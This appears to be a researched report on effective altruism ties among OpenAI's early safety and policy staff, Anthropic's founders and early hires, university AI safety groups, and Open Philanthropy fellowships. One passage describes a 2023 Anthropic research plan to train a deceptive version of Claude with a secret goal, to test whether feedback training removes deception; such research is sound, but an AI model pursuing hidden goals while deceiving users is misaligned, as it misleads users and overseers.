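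Belonging to that circle was not enough to get a job on the team. Effective altruism might give a good programmer a reason to apply to OpenAI instead of Google, but the project needed people who could make hard-to-train learning algorithms work. Amodei therefore recommended that listeners get a doctorate in machine learning or move from a field such as physics, and that they test themselves by quickly rebuilding a model from a recent paper.

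### The safety team to 2020

By November 2017, Amodei was Team Lead for Safety Research, according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). That July, he had told Wiblin that "three or four" people were doing technical safety work.

Some of the later members already had connections to *Concrete Problems*. Olah had co-written it before he moved to OpenAI to work on interpretability. *Concrete Problems* thanked Geoffrey Irving in 2016, and by 2018 he was at OpenAI and publishing with Amodei. Research contacts are enough to explain both moves, and neither man has a confirmed EA tie from before he joined.

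Joshua Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* reports that Musk called an intern a "jackass" at a company meeting for challenging him over AI safety, and that Amodei helped present the intern with a trophy of a golden donkey's backside. The judge in Musk's lawsuit let the jury see a photograph of the trophy. Achiam, the recipient, later became OpenAI's chief futurist. The story suggests that a very junior employee could care a good deal about safety, and that Amodei, who led the safety team, noticed and approved. It doesn't indicate that the effective altruism movement was involved.

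Amodei could also recruit for safety work among OpenAI's existing staff. He told Wiblin that most of his colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could yet do useful work on it. The experiments with human preferences persuaded some of them. Others said this was just machine learning and they couldn't see what it had to do with advanced AI, so Amodei planned to write another paper and try again. A researcher persuaded this way would have joined the safety effort without being recruited through an outside group. Amodei led safety research at OpenAI for some years before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

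### The policy team

In 2017 the safety researchers did a little policy work, mostly on how rival labs might cooperate and how to deal with governments. By February 2019 OpenAI had separate policy staff. Three of them, Clark, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, recorded 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it declined to release in full because people might misuse it.

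Clark, the policy director, had been a technology journalist. He said he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. Companies usually sent lobbyists or former politicians, who he thought knew too little about the technology. Matthew van der Merwe of FHI wrote a policy section for Clark's newsletter, *Import AI*, so Clark worked with someone in existential-risk circles, though he had none of the four EA ties himself. He urged listeners to start their own newsletters, partly to make friends with people they might want to work with.

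Brundage had followed the route that 80,000 Hours recommends. He wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to careers in AI policy while he was a researcher at FHI, and by early 2019 he was working at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was funding FHI by March 2017, so he counts as having worked at an EA-funded organisation. Writing the guide was arguably also participation in the movement, though he was not a rigid advocate of its priorities. In the interview he said he had exaggerated the divide between short-term and long-term concerns about AI, partly in an earlier article for 80,000 Hours. He had come to think that both camps would often want the same policies from the same people.

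Askell, a philosopher, was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. She had been married to William MacAskill, the pledge's co-founder. The Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell* lists her as a research scientist in ethics and policy who worked on responsible AI development and cooperation.

The two halves of the team's work probably drew on different groups of people. Thousands of journalists and former officials have the skills to explain AI to a congressional aide. Fewer people had worked on whether labs should publish dangerous models or how competitors could avoid racing one another, and FHI was one of the places where people studied these questions. If OpenAI wanted researchers on those questions in 2018, it would have met people with EA ties even without seeking them out.

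Michael Page and Cullen O'Keefe also belonged to the policy staff during this period.

### How many had a tie?

The table lists the people known to have worked on safety or policy at OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. It leaves out staff who were less visible. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Person | Before OpenAI | Work at OpenAI | EA connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Baidu, Google | Led safety research | Participation (pledge); adviser to Open Philanthropy |
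| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Safety research | Adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Tom Brown | – | Wrote with the safety team | – |
| Chris Olah | Google | Interpretability | – |
| Geoffrey Irving | – | Safety research | – |
| Joshua Achiam | – | Intern, later chief futurist | – |
| Jack Clark | Journalism | Policy director | None known |
| Miles Brundage | FHI | Policy research | Past work at an EA-funded organisation |
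| Amanda Askell | Philosophy | Ethics and policy research | Participation (pledge) |
| Michael Page | – | Policy | – |
| Cullen O'Keefe | – | Policy | – |

Amodei and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy, which is closest to past work at an EA-funded organisation, although they did it while they were at OpenAI. If that counts as an EA tie, the whole safety team had one in July 2017. If two people without one joined soon afterwards, the share would have dropped to half within months.

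Of the six safety staff named for the period to 2020, two have a confirmed tie to effective altruism, so the true number could be anywhere from two to all six. The first two members were unusually close to the movement, and later recruits joined by more varied routes. A reasonable guess is that around half of the safety staff had ties to the movement by 2020, but any share from a quarter to three-quarters would fit the evidence.

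The range is narrower for the policy staff. Two of the five people named have a confirmed tie to effective altruism, and Page and O'Keefe may also have had one. If Clark had none, the share is between 40 and 80 per cent.

Counting only people who called themselves effective altruists would produce much lower figures. Amodei says he is not part of the movement, and Askell signed a pledge years before OpenAI hired her, which does not show what she called herself when she joined. The safety team was also very small. Even if all "three or four" people doing technical safety work in mid-2017 had EA ties, they made up at most about 7 per cent of OpenAI's staff.

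## Who were Anthropic's founders and first safety hires?

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where most of them had worked on language models, safety or policy. Three have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and a fourth announced in 2019 that he now identified as an effective altruist. Fortune reported that many of the first employees also came from the effective altruism movement. But the company has grown from about 300 people at the end of 2023 to more than 5,000, so its early staff are now a small fraction of its workforce.

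### The departure from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020, according to Expansión's *La paradoja de Dario Amodei* (2026). According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima, the siblings left with "nearly a dozen other employees". Both figures can be right if the smaller one counts only founders, which would mean about half a dozen others left to join Anthropic as employees. The Journal does not name them. Amanda Askell, the philosopher on OpenAI's policy team, also moved to Anthropic as an early employee.

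The group included senior OpenAI staff. Dario was vice president of research, and his team had built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Daniela had co-led the language project and was vice president of safety and policy, according to Financial Express' *Who are Dario and Daniela Amodei?*. Jack Clark ran policy, and Chris Olah worked on interpretability. Counting Daniela, at least twelve people worked on safety or policy at OpenAI at some point between 2016 and 2020. At least six of them went to Anthropic: the Amodeis, Clark, Olah, Askell and Tom Brown, who had helped with the experiments on human preferences.

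Ties to effective altruism don't neatly separate those six from the rest. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Dario and Holden Karnofsky, but he founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, instead of joining Anthropic's staff. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder with whom Dario quarrelled most, had also become interested in some of the movement's ideas through Karnofsky.

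Concern about safety doesn't distinguish the founders from those who stayed at OpenAI either. Joshua Achiam, who had challenged Elon Musk over AI safety as an intern, stayed. In December 2018 he had urged Sam Altman not to make Dario the company's chief ethics officer, according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation. Achiam thought that people with differing views should share the job of ethical oversight, preferably including some from outside the company.

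Former employees told Fortune that the group left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had fallen out personally.

The Journal's account has plenty of evidence for the second explanation. Dario refused to let Brockman work on the language models. In early 2020 Altman accused the siblings of organising complaints about him to the board, and the meeting ended in shouting. When Altman came to Dario's house later that year to ask him to stay, Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Dario also wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good, and put the ideal mix at 75 per cent public good and 25 per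 cent market.

By then Dario had a following inside OpenAI. Colleagues called his circle "the pandas", after the costume he wore to his sister's wedding. Members of the circle might have left because they feared human extinction, wanted to keep working with the people who had built GPT-3, or were sick of the fighting. We can't tell which motive was strongest from the list of people who left.

### The founders

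Reporters usually count seven founders, but between them they have named eight. The table includes all eight. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Founder | Before OpenAI | Work at OpenAI | EA connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Baidu, Google | Vice president of research | Participation (pledge, GiveWell post) |
| Daniela Amodei | Stripe | Vice president of safety and policy | None of the four kinds confirmed; married to Karnofsky |
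| Tom Brown | – | Wrote with the safety team | Participation (pledge) |
| Jack Clark | Journalism | Policy director | Participation (pledge) |
| Ben Mann | – | – | Self-identification (2019) |
| Jared Kaplan | Physics professor | Research consultant | – |
| Sam McCandlish | Postdoctoral researcher | – | – |
| Chris Olah | Google | Interpretability | – |

Dario's involvement goes back furthest. A New York Times investigation, published on 5 November 2026 and translated into Portuguese in Estadão as *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*, describes his interests in 2007, when he was a doctoral student at Princeton. He had just read *The Singularity Is Near*, in which Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would surpass the human brain, and he was following blogs that discussed whether AI could exterminate humanity. He also spent time on GiveWell's online forums. Effective altruism had not yet taken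 shape as a movement, so it can't have been the original source of his worry about AI. He was interested in both AI and effective giving years before 80,000 Hours began advising people to combine them.

Amodei's 2010 guest post for GiveWell's blog shows how he thought about charity. He was deciding whether to give $10,000 to Stop TB, which fought tuberculosis, or VillageReach, which improved vaccine delivery in Africa. According to 凤凰网, GiveWell estimated at the time that Stop TB prevented a death for every $150 to $750 and VillageReach prevented an infant death for about every $545. Amodei thought an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). On that weighting, Stop TB could prevent the equivalent of one infant death for $50 to $375, which is less than VillageReach's $545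 even at the top of the range.

He chose VillageReach anyway, because Stop TB's work depended on governments, clinics, drug supplies and long courses of treatment, and he found it hard to see what each dollar achieved. Few donors in 2010 would have gone to this much trouble, and he reasoned like an effective altruist, whatever he calls himself now. The same year, he became the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge.

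Brown and Clark have also signed the pledge, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* also lists Clark's pledge. His signature counts as participation in the movement, though his background as a journalist might make him look like an outsider.

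The dates when Clark and Brown signed their pledges are unconfirmed, and they affect OpenAI's numbers as well as Anthropic's. If Clark signed while he was OpenAI's policy director, at least three of the five people named on its policy staff had a tie to effective altruism, instead of two. Brown's signature could likewise raise the number for the safety staff from two of six to three. If both men signed only after founding Anthropic, their pledges are not evidence about OpenAI.

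Mann is the only founder known to have publicly called himself an effective altruist. Transformer gives the title of his 2019 blog post as "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". The word "now" suggests he had changed his mind fairly recently, about a year before the group left OpenAI. It is unclear whether he would still describe himself that way.

Daniela's case is harder to classify. Shultz points out that her 2017 wedding website described her and Karnofsky as "both excited about effective altruism", but she later said that she doesn't identify with the terminology. According to To Vima, she got her job at OpenAI through Brockman, a friend from Stripe who often visited her at home.

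The evidence about Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah is less specific. The Times investigation describes all the Amodeis' co-founders as having moved in rationalist and effective altruist communities. That could mean anything from a few dinners with Karnofsky to years of involvement, and it combines two communities that only partly overlap. Kaplan and Olah belonged to the siblings' circle of friends, some of whom shared a flat, and Dario had tutored Olah in mathematics. More than half the founding team lived in a San Francisco group house at one time or another, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which summarises a Journal profile. The Times reported that some founders showed a strong interest in effective altruism while living together.

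Physics may explain some of these connections better than effective altruism does. According to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026), Kaplan went from Stanford to a doctorate at Harvard and a post at Johns Hopkins University, while McCandlish earned a doctorate at Stanford and then did research at Boston University. Dario also studied physics at Stanford and returned there as a postdoctoral researcher. The three men may not have met there, but they had similar training. Kaplan worked with Dario on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and size. Physicists like to look for regularities of this kind, and their interest doesn't depend on a moral philosophy.

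Kaplan told Vox in 2023 that 15 years as a theoretical physicist had taught him "that theorists have no clue what's going on". He wanted to study AI safety through experiments on the most powerful models, which meant working somewhere that could afford to build them. His reasoning supports the same conclusion as the career advice from 80,000 Hours, but he could have reached it on his own.

All the founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Freedom Bunker traces the Amodeis' promise to effective altruism, which is plausible given Dario's history. But the promise alone is poor evidence that a founder belonged to the movement, because rich people were promising to give away their fortunes long before it existed.

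Four of the eight people named as founders therefore have one of the four kinds of tie. Lists of the founders usually name seven people, of whom three or four have such a tie, depending on who is left out. The count would be higher if Daniela Amodei's enthusiasm in 2017 were included, or if Kaplan, McCandlish or Olah turned out to have signed a pledge or joined a group.

### The first employees

Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many came from effective altruism. She interviewed three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. She doesn't give a number for "many" or define "early", and "came from" could refer to people's previous jobs or only to their social circles.

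Her claim is still plausible. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and in 2021 it had little to offer a recruit who didn't care about its mission. The founders would probably have approached people they already knew from safety research, many of whom had met through effective altruism.

Sorting early staff by their last employer could easily miss what Nolan describes, though it seems a more objective test. Of the eight founders and Askell, all but Kaplan came from OpenAI, and he could be listed under either OpenAI or Johns Hopkins. None came straight from an EA-funded nonprofit, yet Dario, Brown, Clark, Mann and Askell all have ties to the movement.

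These nine are also not a representative sample of the first 50 employees, because they include all the founders and already knew one another from OpenAI. Later recruits had to come from more places, and the proportion from universities, nonprofits and other technology companies could be quite different.

By the summer of 2023, the alignment team had people with different instincts about safety. Vox sat in on a meeting where Evan Hubinger, a research scientist, presented a plan to train a deceptive version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It would have one goal that its users knew about and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to find out whether ordinary training on human feedback would remove the deception. Kaplan, a physicist who was leading the meeting, told him not to assume that it wouldn't, because naive deception might disappear simply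 for being inefficient.

Askell gave a very different impression of the company from Nolan's. She told *Wired* in 2025 that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything". This doesn't strictly contradict Nolan's account, because Anthropic was far larger in 2025 than when the founders first staffed it, and a company can employ many effective altruists without making the movement part of its official culture.

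Even so, she probably understated the connection. In July 2023, one of the company's four board members was Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Anthropic was also setting up a Long-Term Benefit Trust that would eventually choose most of the board. According to Vox, its five initial trustees included a former managing director of GiveWell, the head of a foundation that supports effective altruist causes, and Christiano. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026.

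Askell and the Amodeis also had reasons to play down the connection. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor and an early investor in Anthropic, had gone to prison for fraud, and many people in the Trump administration blamed effective altruism for what they saw as exaggerated fears about AI, according to The Standard. Shultz, a hostile critic of the movement, thinks the siblings' denials are insincere, but people do drift away from movements they joined in their twenties.

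### From 300 staff to more than 5,000

Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023 and about 3,000 by May 2026, according to The Information. Nolan put the number at more than 5,000 by November 2026, when the company went public.

Even if all 300 of those people still worked there, they would make up at most 6 per cent of the current staff. We could therefore infer almost nothing about the rest from Nolan's description, even if it were true of all 300.

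The share of Anthropic's current staff with ties to effective altruism depends mostly on whom the company hired after 2023, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose that half of the 300 staff in December 2023 had a tie and that none of the 300 has left. If 5 per cent of the 4,700 people hired since then also have one, the number of connected employees has risen from 150 to 385, but their share has fallen from 50 per cent to just under 8. The share would be about 4 per cent if only 1 per cent of the newer staff had a tie, and about 22 per cent if 20 per cent did.

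The calculation covers the whole company, and a company that sells AI to businesses needs many salespeople, lawyers and product engineers. The safety teams may have changed much less. If Anthropic kept recruiting alignment researchers from the same nonprofits and training programmes, ties to effective altruism could still be common on those teams while becoming rare elsewhere.

The early staff also have influence out of proportion to their numbers. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and Clark runs its institute for studying AI's effects on society. Karnofsky, who joined in 2025 and reports to Kaplan, helps write the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, which apply even to engineers who don't work with any effective altruists. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic reported "regrettable attrition" of 1 per cent over the year to September 2026, according to Freedom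 Bunker. Companies generally use that term for the loss of people they wanted to keep, so few of Anthropic's most valued employees seem to be leaving.

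## What part did university groups play?

Student groups introduced people to the argument for working on AI risk and then helped the most interested act on it. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, what had most increased the good they expected to do. When they answered without a list of options, effective altruism groups ranked at least as high as 80,000 Hours. But there is very little public evidence tracing named students from a group into a lab. Since 2022 AI safety groups have become more separate from effective altruism groups, so a student can now take much the same route without joining the movement.

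### How a group recruits

Gabriel Mukobi was unusually open about the recruiting method. When he announced Stanford AI Alignment in the summer of 2022, he drew his plan as a tree. A broad mix of students was the soil, the most promising were the roots, and he would "funnel" them up the trunk. The Washington Post told his story in an article that the Anchorage Daily News republished as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

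A group usually begins with an introductory reading course. Mukobi advertised his on student mailing lists and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. An effective altruism group's introductory course covers several causes, and members interested in the AI material can take a second course on it. Stanford AI Alignment taught only AI, at introductory and intermediate levels, and its seminar counted for course credit. About 100 students had completed the discussions by July 2023.

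Organisers then talk one to one with the members who seem most promising, and may suggest a conference. The last step is applying to a research programme such as MATS, which began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Each step requires only a little more commitment than the one before. Organisers at Georgia Tech reported placing more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26, which they call an outlier year, and they advise other groups to pick out likely talent during the reading course (Khire, yix and colleagues, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*).

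Many groups could teach the second course, AI Safety Fundamentals, without an expert because someone else had written the curriculum. The course began in Cambridge as AGI Safety Fundamentals. Participants work through set readings over several weeks and discuss them in groups with a facilitator. An OpenAI employee developed the curriculum, so someone at a lab was choosing what students read before they applied for jobs. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (Acelas, 2025) lists the course among the projects that gave the field a supply of trained people before the boom of 2022.

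BlueDot Impact, which runs courses of this kind, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time on AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours. Many of them would have entered the field anyway. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10 per cent more likely to enter it, which would mean the courses added nearly 100 people. The figures cover far more than jobs at labs.

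### Who started the groups, and who paid

The effective altruism groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard are much older than those at some other leading universities, where the groups started in 2016 or later. Most AI safety groups started after the effective altruism groups. In the 18 months to July 2023, AI safety groups appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard and MIT.

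Faculty did some of the early work at Stanford. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped the epidemiologist Steve Luby develop a first-year class on preventing human extinction. Edwards expected students to worry about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some worried more about machines destroying humanity. Open Philanthropy later gave Edwards and Luby more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which funds student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group.

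Open Philanthropy also paid student organisers directly. By 2023 its university fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, with $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. Few student societies can pay their leaders a professional salary, which would have let organisers treat running the group as a job. The money counts as past EA funding.

Mukobi thought Stanford lagged behind Berkeley because younger members of Berkeley's faculty were doing alignment research. Berkeley students could therefore enter the field by working for a professor as well as through a student group, and it would be hard to tell afterwards whether the professor or the group had mattered more. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which helps students found new groups, ranks those at Berkeley, Harvard and MIT among the field's strongest sources of talent. It also says a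 vaguely interested student can become a full-time hire in 6 to 12 months. However, its organisers are trying to persuade people to start groups, and they don't say how often this happens.

The organisers whose careers are easiest to follow did not go straight to labs. Mukobi stayed at Stanford for a master's degree in computer science. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group, joined 80,000 Hours. Such people can still affect lab hiring by advising others, but a search of lab staff lists for former group presidents would miss them.

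### The 2020 survey

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy ran the survey between September and November 2020 to help decide which projects to fund. They asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people with promising careers, preferably people who had come to their attention since mid-2017. As a guide, Open Philanthropy told the advisers to recommend someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see that person barred from the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. Open Philanthropy offered each person $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

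Rose and Zabel first asked respondents to choose the four factors in their lives that had most increased their expected positive impact. They then showed respondents a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, and asked how much each had helped or hindered. "Slightly helped" scored one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, with matching negative scores for hindrance.

Open Philanthropy also multiplied each answer by a weight, its advisers' guess at how much good that respondent's career would do. A group would get 200 points if a respondent with a weight of 20 said it helped a lot (20 × 10), and the same 200 if a respondent with a weight of 200 said it helped slightly (200 × 1). OpenAI scored much better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate their own employer as helpful. Its weighted score therefore partly reflects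 what the advisers thought of OpenAI.

In the weighted answers to the unprompted questions, local and student groups ranked first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. They ranked fourth or seventh on the prompted questions. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th unprompted to first or second prompted. It advised readers to mostly ignore that result, because it was running the survey, could see who had written each answer and funded many of the other items on the list. The jump also suggests that a prompt can lead people to credit things they like, though it may sometimes remind them of help they had forgotten.

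LessWrong was in the second tier, scoring near the top on some measures and much lower on others. This ranking understates the rationalist community's part, because Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings were counted separately and reached the top tier. Particular people also mattered a great deal, through conversations and advice. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose divided the credit among people's most important influences, and organisations got about 40 per cent, specific people 30, writings 15, and groups and other discussion forums 10. Groups can top a ranking of single items and still have a small share of the total, because the credit for organisations was spread over many organisations.

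Personal contacts also played some part in how 79 of the 217 first came across the ideas, at a median age of 20. No more than two respondents named the same person as their introducer, so the movement did not depend on a few recruiters at this stage.

Most of the credit for groups went to those at a handful of universities. University groups earned 64 per cent of the points for all groups in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021), or 76 per cent when the points were weighted. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone earned 44 per cent, or 53 per cent weighted. The other 11 universities' groups in Rose's top 15, including MIT's, shared only about 8 per cent of the weighted points. Berkeley was not in the top 15 and would have added another 4 per cent.

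Plenty of MIT students evidently reached longtermist work without much help from a campus group, which suggests that a strong group isn't essential. About 7 per cent of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8 per cent each for Oxford and Cambridge, which have well over twice as many undergraduates. Open Philanthropy calculated that an MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one from Oxford or Cambridge. MIT's concentration of scientists may explain the difference, or the advisers may simply have known more people from MIT.

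Rose acknowledged that the survey consisted mainly of success stories. Students put off by a group would not have been invited, even if they far outnumbered those it inspired. The advisers chose people they knew, which favours people who had made contacts through a group, and some advisers worked for organisations on the list. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited. Running a group may have changed their lives, but students who start a group about human extinction would probably have done something about the issue anyway.

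Respondents also had to judge from memory, years later, what would have happened to them otherwise. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named one organisation, writing or forum among their most important influences but, when shown the list, ranked a different one above it. Most of the influences they described probably dated from 2015 to 2018, before the AI safety groups at Stanford and elsewhere existed. The respondents also included people in biosecurity and community building, so their answers can't be used to calculate the share of lab staff who came through student groups.

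### First contact across the movement

The EA Survey is open to anyone in the movement and covers far more people. In 2020, 16.3 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact and 12.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 How People Get Involved in EA*. By 2024 the figures were 17.9 and 15.8 per cent, and another 12.7 per cent named a book, article or blog post. The share naming LessWrong had fallen from 39.1 per cent in 2014 to single digits.

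Local and university groups accounted for only about 8 per cent of first contacts with effective altruism in 2024. But 30.6 per cent of respondents, and 40.5 per cent of the most engaged, said a group had been important in getting them involved. Groups seem to do more to keep people who have already heard of the movement than to find new ones. For example, someone may hear about AI risk on a podcast at 17 but do nothing about it until a university club offers a course and a chance to meet others who are interested.

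These figures also have a selection problem, because the organisations named in the answers help to circulate the survey. Nearly a fifth of the 2024 respondents reached it through 80,000 Hours, and leaving them out cuts the organisation's share of first contacts from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent. People who attended one meeting and never returned are unlikely to fill in the survey. Respondents also have to remember where they first came across an idea, which is hard when a friend, a website and a book were all involved.

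### The charge of pressing one cause

The Washington Post's article described wealthy donors recruiting "an army of elite college students" to put rogue AI ahead of other threats. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the movement had hijacked the conversation. She and other critics thought it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions. Edwards objected that students were learning from online forums where commenters took the place of expert reviewers, and he called the result "a kind of alternate universe".

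Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. The Global Challenges Project, which runs free three-day workshops for students, tells visitors to its website that they are right to be sceptical. Luby thought nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response too, but that the speculative risks had not received enough attention from others. 80,000 Hours also defends recruiting in general, saying it mostly prompts people to think harder about their careers and doesn't force them down a path.

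Students were free to leave, and Mukobi was not easily persuaded. He cared about animal welfare when he joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and at first he found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He changed his mind as the technology improved, so the club was not solely responsible. But these replies don't address the point about money. An organiser whose salary depends on running an AI safety group can hardly spend the term arguing that climate change matters more. Levine also concedes, as part of the defence, that Open Philanthropy had picked a cause and wanted more people to work on it.

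### The separation from effective altruism

Mukobi was already keeping some distance from the movement in September 2022, when he emailed Stanford students about AI without mentioning effective altruism or longtermism. He promised a world free of disease and poverty if AI went well and warned of extinction if it didn't. Two months later Sam Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, which gave other organisers a reason to distance themselves too. The group also stopped giving away Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after an old racist message he had written surfaced in January 2023.

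Funding for effective altruism groups and AI safety groups also separated. Open Philanthropy first passed its support for the effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2025 it closed its university programme and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded the year before. Open Philanthropy said it still thought highly of student groups but that organisers needed more active support than it could give.

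Kairos offers that support through its Pathfinder Fellowship, which is only for groups that work on AI safety or policy. Fellows get regular calls with an experienced organiser, $500 to start with, and then a budget for expenses such as rooms and meals. Kairos said groups would receive about as much as before, but it offered personal stipends only to some graduate students, whereas an undergraduate could previously get $80,000. In 2026 Kairos announced it had raised $50 million. It has also taken over the Global Challenges Project and funds the seeding initiative. The initiative's founders counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities and looked for students to start more.

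The separation is incomplete. Effective altruism's own opportunities board advertises the Pathfinder Fellowship and lists increased engagement with the movement as one of the fellowship's benefits. But someone who joined MIT's AI safety group in 2025 could read many of the same papers as a member of an effective altruism group, get the same career advice and end up in the same job without having any of the four ties. The share of new lab staff with a tie could therefore fall even if student groups were sending the labs as many people as before.

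## What did Open Philanthropy's fellowships and early-career grants lead to?

Besides paying student organisers, Open Philanthropy gave money directly to people who might work on AI risk. Between 2018 and 2022 it chose 41 doctoral students as AI Fellows. At least two had worked at DeepMind or OpenAI by the time they won the award, but the number who joined a lab afterwards is unconfirmed. Other grants paid for people to study or change careers, and the recipients whose later jobs are easiest to trace went to nonprofits, academic research and a government institute. Open Philanthropy mostly picked people who were already very able or already committed, so its money may not have changed their careers even if many of them took lab jobs.

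### The AI Fellows programme

The Open Phil AI Fellowship was open to full-time doctoral students in any country working on any topic in AI or machine learning. Fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research expenses, and their tuition and fees each year until the end of the fifth year of their doctorate, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020).

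Open Philanthropy said in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* that it chose fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale impacts a central focus of their research. It wanted to support a small group of promising researchers and build a community among them, with gatherings once or twice a year. Fellows decided for themselves which research was most valuable.

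None of these criteria required involvement in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy was more explicit about seeking shared values when it awarded two other AI scholarships in 2018, worth about $159,000 together. Their purpose was to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers" in technical safety, according to a grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)*.

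The table lists every AI Fellow by class. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Class | Applicants | Approximate cost | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | $1.245 million | Aditi Raghunathan, Chris Maddison, Felix Berkenkamp, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner, Noam Brown, Ruth Fong |
| 2019 | More than 175 | $2.325 million | Aidan Gomez, Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo, Lydia T. Liu, Max Simchowitz, Pratyusha Kalluri, Siddharth Karamcheti, Smitha Milli |
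| 2020 | More than 380 | $2.3 million | Alex Tamkin, Clare Lyle, Cody Coleman, Dami Choi, Dan Hendrycks, Ethan Perez, Frances Ding, Leqi Liu, Peter Henderson, Stanislav Fort |
| 2021 | 397 | $1.3 million | Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan, Tan Zhi-Xuan |
| 2022 | – | $1.84 million | Adam Gleave, Cassidy Laidlaw, Cynthia Chen, Daniel Kunin, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Lauro Langosco, Maksym Andriushchenko, Qian Huang, Usman Anwar, Zhijing Jin |

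Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* misstates the total as four fellows and $1 million, though it names five people. Good Ventures lists $1.3 million for five fellows, which matches the number of people named.

The five classes cost Open Philanthropy about $9 million, or roughly $220,000 per fellow. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost for five of the 2022 fellows. In the four classes with published application numbers, Open Philanthropy chose 30 people from more than 1,100 applications, or under 3 per cent.

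### Counting the lab jobs

Maddison was already a research scientist at DeepMind when he won his fellowship, and had been a founding member of the project that built AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Gauthier had spent time at OpenAI before starting his doctorate at MIT. The two make up about 5 per cent of the 41. Neither man's biography describes safety work at a lab, so none of the 41 is confirmed to have held a safety role at one. The fellowship can't have led either man to his lab, because both had arrived before they won it.

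The count also depends on whether Google Brain is treated as part of DeepMind. Google merged Brain, its other main AI research group, into DeepMind in 2023. Gomez was a student researcher at Brain when he became a fellow, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, and Tamkin had also spent time there. Including Brain would double the total to four, or about 10 per cent.

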